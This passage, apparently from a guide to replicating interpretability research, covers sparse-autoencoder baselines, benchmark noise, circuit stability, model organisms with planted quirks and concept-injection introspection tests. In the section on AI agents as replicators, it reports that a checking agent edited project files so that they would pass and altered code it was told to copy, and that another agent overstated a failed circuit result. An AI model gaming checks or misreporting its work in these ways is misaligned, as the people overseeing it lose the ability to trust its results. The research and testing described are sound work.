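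The correction doesn't help when a random network contains real information about its input, as with the sentiment probe on the untrained BERT. In such cases, replicators need to compare their results with those from random networks, and the paper suggests further baselines that rule out other explanations. For example, training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do when there is nothing to learn. Many of these tests take little compute because they don't require training another language model.

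Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the comparison with random networks to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used a method called automated interpretability scoring, in which a language model describes a feature and tries to identify the text that activated it from that description. They scored 100 features per SAE this way. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, especially in the larger models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

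Like the probe on the untrained BERT, an SAE on a random network may be picking up individual words. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models most features still responded to one or a few. The automated score did not reflect this difference because a description like "activates on the word *percent*" is easy to verify.

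Retraining sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with several seeds can reveal problems that automated interpretability scores don't detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, although many still had high interpretability scores.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline they fixed the decoder vectors at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder vectors. In a milder version, they allowed the decoder vectors to move, but only as long as their cosine with the random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. They trained the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B and report these headline scores:

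| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that an SAE can score well even if its feature directions are close to random. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because the rest of the SAE trained normally in each baseline. With a frozen decoder, for example, the encoder can still learn when to activate each feature.

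An early paper on the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found that learned features consistently beat its baselines on automated interpretability, but those baselines activated on more of the text than the SAE features did. An SAE with frozen parts is a harder baseline to beat because it still learns to activate only a few features at a time, so the two findings are compatible.

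Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3), while TopK recovered 99.9%. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the common ones. TopK found the most true features in both tests even though it was the least stable of the four types in the GPT-2 comparison, so measuring stability across seeds can't replace testing for correctness.

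### Noise in SAE benchmarks

Researchers compare SAEs on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests that includes several of the measures above. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench evaluations five times on the same SAE with a different seed each time, so any difference between the scores had to come from the tests themselves.

The standard deviation varied widely between tests. It was 0.2% of the average score for the most consistent tests, 0.5% for automated interpretability, and 23% for one version of targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes features associated with one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. If the standard deviation across the five runs is s, two single scores need to differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. For automated interpretability,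 this threshold is 0.016. The gap of 0.03 in Korznikov and colleagues' results is larger, so the fully trained SAEs probably have a small advantage, although the noise may differ between SAEs.

Chanin then tested whether the benchmark can distinguish four similar SAE designs, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains each design once and picks the one with the highest score may therefore be choosing a lucky seed.

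Two tests also appeared to measure the wrong thing. Some versions of TPP and of spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether removing features makes a biased classifier less biased, gave lower scores the longer the SAE trained. On artificial data with known features, some versions of SCR also gave better SAEs lower scores. Chanin recommends against using either. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing he calls sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the standard five.

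### Does a useful decomposition have to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose argue that researchers should regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. On this view, two SAEs can differ and both be useful, just as one map can divide a country into counties and another can divide it into river basins. This view supports using SAEs as tools, but it gives up the claim that each feature is a basic unit of the model's own computation.

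The defence then depends on evidence that SAEs are useful, and this evidence is mixed. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using SAEs on practical (downstream) tasks. Korznikov and colleagues count such results among the reasons to doubt that SAEs recover meaningful features. According to Jedryszek and Crook, a large study by Kantamneni and colleagues in the same year found that probes built on SAE features outperformed good probes built directly on the activations on some datasets, but not consistently.

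Such comparisons depend heavily on what researchers count, as Jedryszek and Crook's own steering results show. Their weight penalty appeared to double the success rate, from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts. However, they tested only features that had a valid description, and these made up all 300 features sampled without the penalty but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If features without a description count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

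*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts usefulness as a standard but notes that tests of usefulness can also produce false positives if they lack a baseline and a margin of error. To test a claim that a feature detects harmful requests, for instance, replicators could compare the feature with a simple probe on the raw activations. They would not need to find the same feature in a second SAE unless the original authors had also claimed that it is a natural unit of the model.

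### How circuits change between runs

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is a method for finding circuits that treats the model as a network of components joined by edges, each carrying one component's output to another. The researcher supplies pairs of prompts, such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to" and a corrupted version in which another name replaces the second "Anna". The method estimates how much the model's preference for "Tom" would change if a single edge carried the value it has on the corrupted prompt.

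Testing every edge separately would take a very large number of runs. EAP-IG instead uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the result responds to a small change:

score(edge) ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ḡ

Here a_clean and a_corrupted are the activations that the edge carries for the two prompts, and ḡ is the gradient averaged over several steps between them. Averaging makes the estimate more accurate because the gradient at the original prompt alone may poorly predict the effect of a large change. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores and adds more until the kept edges connect the input to the output.

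Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to three tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, J, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of the same size share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges. Circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

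| What changed | Average J | Edges in common, if sizes are equal | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples resampled from the original set | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New set of examples from the same generator | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

The first row comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing a sample of the same size from the original examples, with repeats allowed. On average, such a sample contains about 63% of the original examples, which may partly explain why the circuits varied more than with entirely new sets. The second row is the better guide for a group that plans to write its own test sentences. The figure for paraphrases covers only two of the three tasks, so it is not fully comparable. Circuits in GPT-2 were more stable and more accurate than those in the larger Llama models, so results from GPT-2 may give too favourable an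 impression of the method.

The choice of settings could matter even more. For the task of completing a date with a later year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of the method returned a circuit with 28 edges and an error of 19%. Changing how the method combined scores across examples and what it substituted for the original activations gave a circuit with 10 edges and an error of 20%. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The circuits for the task with the two names also differed, but each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so we can learn little about how the model works from their differences.

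*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes part of this variation to backup pathways. If several pathways can each produce the behaviour, a test of whether a circuit is sufficient cannot single out one of them, even with more examples. The paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit until researchers have an experiment that can distinguish between them.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the average overlap between repeated runs along with the circuit, so that replicators could use it as a benchmark. If circuits from repeated runs of the original method on new examples have an average Jaccard index of 0.79, an overlap of 0.75 between the published circuit and a replication is about as high as anyone could expect. An overlap of 0.2 would need an explanation other than variation between runs.

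## Repeating a mechanism claim with new code and on other models

Rerunning the same code with other seeds or examples can't expose a bug in it, because every run has the same bug. A replicator who rewrites the code from the published description is unlikely to make the same mistake, so the two programs' results will probably differ. The replicator can use the difference to narrow the search for the cause, but it doesn't show which program is wrong or whether the description left something out.

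Bai and colleagues built a checking agent that had no access to the write-up's results. It found a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66 because it applied the stated method to the full dataset, while the original script used only the first 20 examples.

A paper can also describe its data incorrectly. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where a model can either recall the fact (Apple) or copy the false statement (Google). They wrote that they had kept only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues found that this was true for 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia 6.9B, but for only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2 small. Running the original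 analysis on the original file would not have revealed the problem. After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still found the main results in both models.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model performs the task with two names on which Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG. Researchers call it indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reported that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small do most of this work, in three steps:

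1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Four other classes of head support or modify these steps. One class, the backup name movers, copies the name only when researchers disable the regular name movers.

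To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads outside it by mean ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name it is. They then compared the circuit, F, with the full model, M, using logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities:

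faithfulness = average[F(correct name) − F(other name)] / average[M(correct name) − M(other name)] × 100%

The circuit scored 87%. Wang and colleagues also set stricter tests, such as whether the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, and reported that it failed the hardest of them.

### How far the 87% depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, wrote their own software for circuit tests and varied the procedure while leaving the circuit alone. (This is Joseph Miller, not the Miller who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.)

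| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Disable connections between components instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with those from a single other sentence (resample ablation) instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore the word positions at which the circuit says each head matters | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
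| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than for prompts that name the recipient first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The last change is only in the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 100%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%.

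Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, but they tested it by disabling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead disabled connections at those positions, which matches the claim best, the median score was well over 100%. A score over 100% means the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the model does. Since the circuit is supposed to match the model, this result is no better than 87%. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single procedure, so the circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences.

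The 87% score depends on the test as well as the circuit, but that doesn't show that the 26 heads are the wrong ones. A replicator who gets 60% or 120% should compare procedures before doubting the circuit. Comparing scores across papers is also risky, since Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if ablation means replacing activations with zeros, which destroys that information, but not if it means replacing them with activations from another input, which changes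 nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network when researchers compared their output with the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues had all three methods disable connections and scored them against the other circuit, the methods recovered it perfectly.

Researchers therefore have to decide what the circuit should explain. For IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation includes the components that make GPT-2 produce a name at all, while a circuit found with mean ablation leaves those out and explains only how GPT-2 chooses between the two names.

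### Mistakes that the circuit does not make

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same circuit on the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The table shows how often the circuit picked the same name as the full model. (Their faithfulness score uses a different baseline from the original, so 0.956 is not comparable with 87%. Optimal ablation replaces activations with constants chosen to keep the output close to the full model's.)

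| Ablation | Faithfulness | Same name when GPT-2 is right | Same name when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

A program that always gave the correct name would score 100% and 0% in the last two columns. Under mean ablation, the circuit behaves much like such a program, so it explains how GPT-2 could solve the task better than it explains what GPT-2 does. This barely affects the faithfulness score because GPT-2 makes so few errors. Wrong answers tend to be close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, but this does not fully explain the gap between the two columns, which remained when Zhang and colleagues compared wrong answers with equally close correct ones.

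Some of the missing computation is in other attention heads. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and word position to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit matched about 137 more errors but about 106 fewer correct answers, so its overall agreement with GPT-2 barely improved. It is still a much better account of why the model fails.

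### Looking for the same circuit in other models

A mechanism can recur only where the behaviour does, so replicators should measure the behaviour first. Published figures conflict even for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports 57% on the same measure and concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve the task, which would leave replicators no behaviour to explain. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts or the code probably differ. The 57% figure looks like the outlier, because Zhang and colleagues found 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, an error rate close to that of Wang and colleagues.

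The circuit is less clear-cut in other models. GPT-2 small has three main name movers, and each copies the name it attends to more than 95% of the time by Wang and colleagues' measure. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma-3-4B, the strongest such head accounts for only 27% of the effect, and three of the top ten show no sign of copying names. The effect seems to be spread over many heads. The circuit also varies with the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that the circuits fell into groups according to sentence structure, with more and smaller groups in Pythia-160M than in GPT-2 small.

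Labels can also overstate what a head does. An earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M had called one head a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested that head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A replicator who searched another model for an equivalent head would be looking for a previous-token head that Pythia-160M itself may not have.

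Dotsinski and colleagues extended their replication from GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B to Llama 3.1 8B. In the two original models, a few attention heads largely determine whether the model recalls the fact or copies the false statement. In Llama, a single head contributed heavily to the false answer, but several heads supported the true one, and the heads were much less specialised overall.

Even in the original models, the finding was narrower than it looked. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the false answer's score fell markedly, probably because the model could no longer complete a repeated sentence. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and adjusting the chosen heads did not work for subjects that were rare in the dataset. Ortu and colleagues also wrote that the models hold factual information at the position of the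 subject ("iPhone"), but for Pythia 6.9B, neither the original results nor the new ones from the same setup supported this.

Llama 3.1 8B differs from GPT-2 small in size, design and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these weakened the specialisation. Trott's comparison of previous-token heads is easier to interpret because all his Pythia models had the same training data. The heads' timing was more consistent than their depth. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest previous-token attention across all sizes and seeds. The remaining variation was partly systematic, since larger models developed the heads earlier and faster and ended up with stronger ones.

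### Repeating "Scaling Monosemanticity" on an open model

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reported that SAEs find interpretable features in a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers can use them to steer the model. In one example, the team set a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its normal maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby shop. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

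Outsiders can't access Claude's activations, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested both claims with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They counted a feature as representing a concept only if it activated reliably when the concept occurred in the text and changing the feature changed the concept's role in the output. This is a stricter test than automated interpretability scoring, which uses only the text that activates a feature.

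The replication reproduced the basic results. The SAEs yielded recognisable features, and steering with them could change Llama's output. But the effect of steering depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Features with similar themes were hard to tell apart, and some features activated in unexpected contexts.

The replication used a different model and different SAEs, so these problems don't show that the examples from Claude were wrong. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, and a better SAE might separate coffee from coffins. But Anthropic phrased its claims as being about large models, not just Claude 3 Sonnet. As a test of those broader claims, the replication supports the existence of interpretable, steerable features but counts against assuming that any given feature will work reliably.

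### One task, several algorithms: modular addition

Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour dial. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. If a and b have the angles θa and θb, it combines them using the identity

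cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

and a matching one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by how well its angle fits:

score(c) ∝ cos(θa + θb − θc)

The score is highest when c is the correct sum. The network does this on several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each, and adds up the scores.

It would be natural to conclude that this is how transformers learn modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on the same task and found that small changes to the design or the starting weights could lead to a different algorithm. They named the known one the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates, which leads to

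score(c) ∝ |cos((θa − θb)/2)| × cos(θa + θb − θc)

The correct answer still scores highest, but the extra factor shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint then lies near the centre and gives little information about the sum. Replicators can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the score on a given circle depends on the distance between a and b, as it does in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Some networks used both algorithms in parallel.

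Researchers still disagree about whether these are different solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks all implement a single, more abstract algorithm, and that earlier work mistook differences between neurons for differences in method. Both sides could be right at different levels of description. The claim that networks place numbers on circles and combine several circles replicates widely, but the claim that they multiply sines and cosines does not.

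### Test models with planted behaviours

Researchers often test whether an interpretability tool can detect hidden behaviour by training a model, called a model organism, to behave in some odd way and then checking whether the tool finds that behaviour. If the tool succeeds, another group can repeat the test on the same model organism with new code, but any peculiarity that came from the first group's training would be present in both tests.

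Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this matters. They built 61 model organisms from two open models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

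They used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a finished model by training it on example conversations, documents about the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh worked the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise naturally. They also trained 96 more models to imitate the conversations of a model that already showed the quirk.

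A quirk is easier to detect when a model shows it more often, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until versions of the same quirk appeared at similar rates. They also excluded a group of submarine models because another language model could guess the quirk from ordinary output.

The results of four interpretability tools still depended heavily on how the studied models were trained. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success rate varied substantially between models that behaved almost identically. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to find across different quirks, tools and base models. Quirks that were part of the original training were often harder to find, and those learned by imitation were usually much harder.

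These models are small and their quirks are harmless, so the effect may be a different size in a large model that has learned to deceive. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because most published tests use the kinds of training that made quirks easier to find, and a tool that succeeds on one model organism may fail on another with the same quirk.

### AI agents as replicators

Rewriting experiments takes time, and AI agents could do much of the work. Bai and colleagues' checker, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, tests whether a project's conclusions match its evidence, whether its results recur, and whether they extend to new models or data. The checker usually took under half an hour on a project by an AI agent and about an hour on one by humans, while human experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

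The experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The checker caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The checker's agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when Bai and colleagues took away its access to the code, or let it read the code but not run it.

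Some of the 51 extra failures may not be errors, because they came from different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. Only one expert reviewed each project, and that expert was one of the paper's authors. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited a project's files so that they would pass, and it sometimes changed code it was instructed to copy exactly. Replicators who use such an agent should give it read-only access to the original files and compare the code it ran with the code it received.

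A harder problem is that the model may remember the published findings. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Its explanations often matched those of the human researchers. But when they asked the model about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions, though the agent never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

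Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its experimental results by gradually replacing them with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of each result was noise, and then it fell substantially. The fall shows that the agent wasn't simply reciting the paper, but before that point it may have either recognised a pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory. Newer models were probably trained on more of the literature, so the risk of their answering from memory is unlikely to have gone away.

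An agent's agreement with a famous paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is right. The agent's code and raw measurements are more useful because a person can inspect and rerun them. Replicators can also give the agent shuffled results as a control, or an unpublished circuit.

### Choosing models for a replication

1. Start with the original model and new code. If the effect doesn't recur there, a failure on another model will be impossible to interpret.
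2. Write down which models the claim covers and what has to match, such as the algorithm, the type of head or its depth.
3. Measure the behaviour in each candidate model, and set aside those that can't do the task. Keep the prompts that the remaining models get wrong and analyse them separately.
4. Change one thing at a time where possible, such as the seed or the size of a Pythia model. Only then move to a family with a different design and different data, such as OLMo, Gemma or Llama.
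5. For a claim about a detection tool, vary how the test models acquired the behaviour, and include at least one that learned it during its main training.
6. Fix the list before looking at any results, and report every model on it.

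## Testing claims about models that outsiders cannot open

Outside researchers can test Anthropic's findings about Claude's activations only by trying the method on an open-weight model and then judging how far the result applies to Claude. They have done this for two findings: that Claude can sometimes detect when a researcher has altered its activations, and that it keeps a small set of concepts, separate from the rest of its processing, that it can report and reason with.

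### How concept injection works

A model might write that it is thinking about the sea simply because its training text contains such sentences. To find out whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put known concepts into the activations of Claude models and checked whether the models reported them. The experiment has four steps:

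1. Record the activations just before the model answers the request "Tell me about oceans", and subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference, v, represents "oceans".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, add the vector to the activations h at one layer, with α setting the strength: h′ = h + αv.
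4. Ask the same question without an injection, to see how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

Lindsey used 50 words and had another Claude model grade the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim had to come before the word itself, because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason could work out from its own text that something is wrong, without any access to its activations.

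Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the network). Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones made the text incoherent. In one failed trial, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect a thought, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

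The 20% figure is inexact because it is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and such a search tends to favour lucky combinations. Lindsey also tried a reworded prompt that let the model talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming to detect it. Opus 4.1 succeeded in 18% of 50 trials with this prompt (95% confidence interval about 10% to 31%).

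The result also depends on how a model was trained after its initial training on text. Versions of Claude without this later training gave correct reports no more often than false alarms, and some versions trained not to refuse requests often reported thoughts in the control trials. So another company's model could fail the test because of its later training.

### Detection in open-weight models

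Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others, and ran more than 60,000 injection trials on Qwen and 26,000 on Llama. Both models detected injections, at rates that ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% in Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% in Llama, depending on the layer. A later experiment in the paper gives a peak of 36.6% for what seems to be the same condition in Qwen, so Qwen's true maximum is uncertain. There were no false positives in 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, but these are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent.

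*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same basic pattern in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, though in Qwen3-32B it appeared with only one of the two prompts tried. Qwen2.5-72B did not show the pattern and almost never reported an injection.

| | Lindsey | Lederman and Mahowald | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine released Claude models | Two open models with 235 and 405 billion parameters | Five open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters |
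| Concepts | 50 | 821 | 32 |
| Tokens with the injection | Question and answer | Question and answer | Question only, except in Gemma 3 27B |
| What counts as detection | Claims detection, then names the concept | Claims detection; naming counted separately | Chooses the option "injected" |
| Incoherent answers | Count as failures | Left out | Reported as invalid |
| Most effective layer | About two thirds of the way through | In the first third | Layer 2 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B |

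Because of these differences, the rates in open models can't be compared directly with the 20% for Claude. The closest figure is the share of coherent answers in which Lederman and Mahowald's models claimed detection and named the right concept, which peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Even these rates may be too high, because the grading model was instructed to be very lenient and accept, for example, "cold" for "snow".

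The most effective layer also differs. If detection in Claude and in the open models comes from the same mechanism, it seems to be much earlier in the open ones. A replication that injected concepts only at two thirds of Qwen's depth could have missed most of the effect.

Singh and colleagues also cite replications by other groups. Vogel found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect injections after the prompt was adjusted. Rivera and Africa reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms, but only after training a model for the task. Their result shows that a model can learn to detect injections, but it provides little evidence about whether the ability arises without such training.

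A model may also register an injection without reporting it. For trials in which their models denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald computed what the model would answer at each layer if it skipped the remaining layers. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. On unrelated questions, injections lowered the ratio instead. Qwen2.5-72B might therefore have a similar signal when it denies detecting an injection, though nobody can tell from the denials alone.

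### Naming the injected concept

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are separate abilities. On their account, the models detect that something is unusual but have no internal access to what it is, and they name the concept correctly only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

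Lederman and Mahowald's best evidence comes from the models' wrong guesses. If a model had partial access to the concept, it should make related mistakes, such as guessing "river" for "oceans". Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. When asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may fall back on a default when it has no better answer. Llama doesn't default to "apple" when asked to name a word, and Lederman and Mahowald could not explain why it guesses "apple" too.

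One objection is that the lenient grader counted related words as correct, which removes near misses from the list of wrong guesses. But three further experiments point the same way:

- When the researchers made the model say the concept word before the question, correct naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, while detection improved by at most 11.4.
- When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but at the later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
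- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average, as if the injection needed time to overcome the default.

Lindsey's data contain hints of the same behaviour in Claude. A version of Opus 4 trained not to refuse most often named "apple" and "elephant" in its false alarms. Vectors with no known meaning could also trigger detection, though random ones had to be much larger and did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The words Claude then named followed no clear pattern. Lindsey suspected Claude was making them up but thought the detection might still be genuine.

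Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found contrary evidence in 2026. After an injection ended, their model still held information that let it pick the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising that anything was injected. Most tests that require a model to name the injected concept share this problem, because the vector that represents a concept also makes the model more likely to mention it.

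### A control that the researchers reinterpreted

Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no. Injections did not increase the number of yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same for nearly all of the 20 questions of this kind that they asked, although Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of trials.

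They then wrote questions that looked more like the original prompt. They told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands, or that Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow, and asked whether this was happening. At one layer and strength, Qwen said yes to the hands in 29% of trials and to the cow in 16.3%. Qwen detected real injections more often at the same setting, so its tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect there.

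In another control, the researchers injected a concept into the model while it read a conversation between a researcher and a different model. The model doing the reading had to say whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. It had no evidence about the other model, but for injections at many layers it said yes as often as when asked about itself. For injections at some early layers, it said yes much less often about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state.

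However, the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, detection at those early layers also dropped. When they shortened the prompt about the other model, the rate of yes answers rose well above the rate for the long version, though it often stayed below the rate for questions about the model itself. They now say they are less confident in direct access, and they explain why in an appendix.

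This correction didn't require any new access to Claude, but it did require a model on which outsiders could run thousands more injections.

### A prompt that resembles an injection

Lindsey's experiment has only two kinds of trial, with an injection and without. The statements "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are both true in trials with an injection and both false in trials without one. A model that can detect only that something is unusual would therefore get the same score as one that specifically detects injections.

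To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call the gaslight condition. They changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every answer. The table shows how often three of their models answered that a thought had been injected when the only other option was that nothing had happened.

| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Gaslight prompt |
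|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
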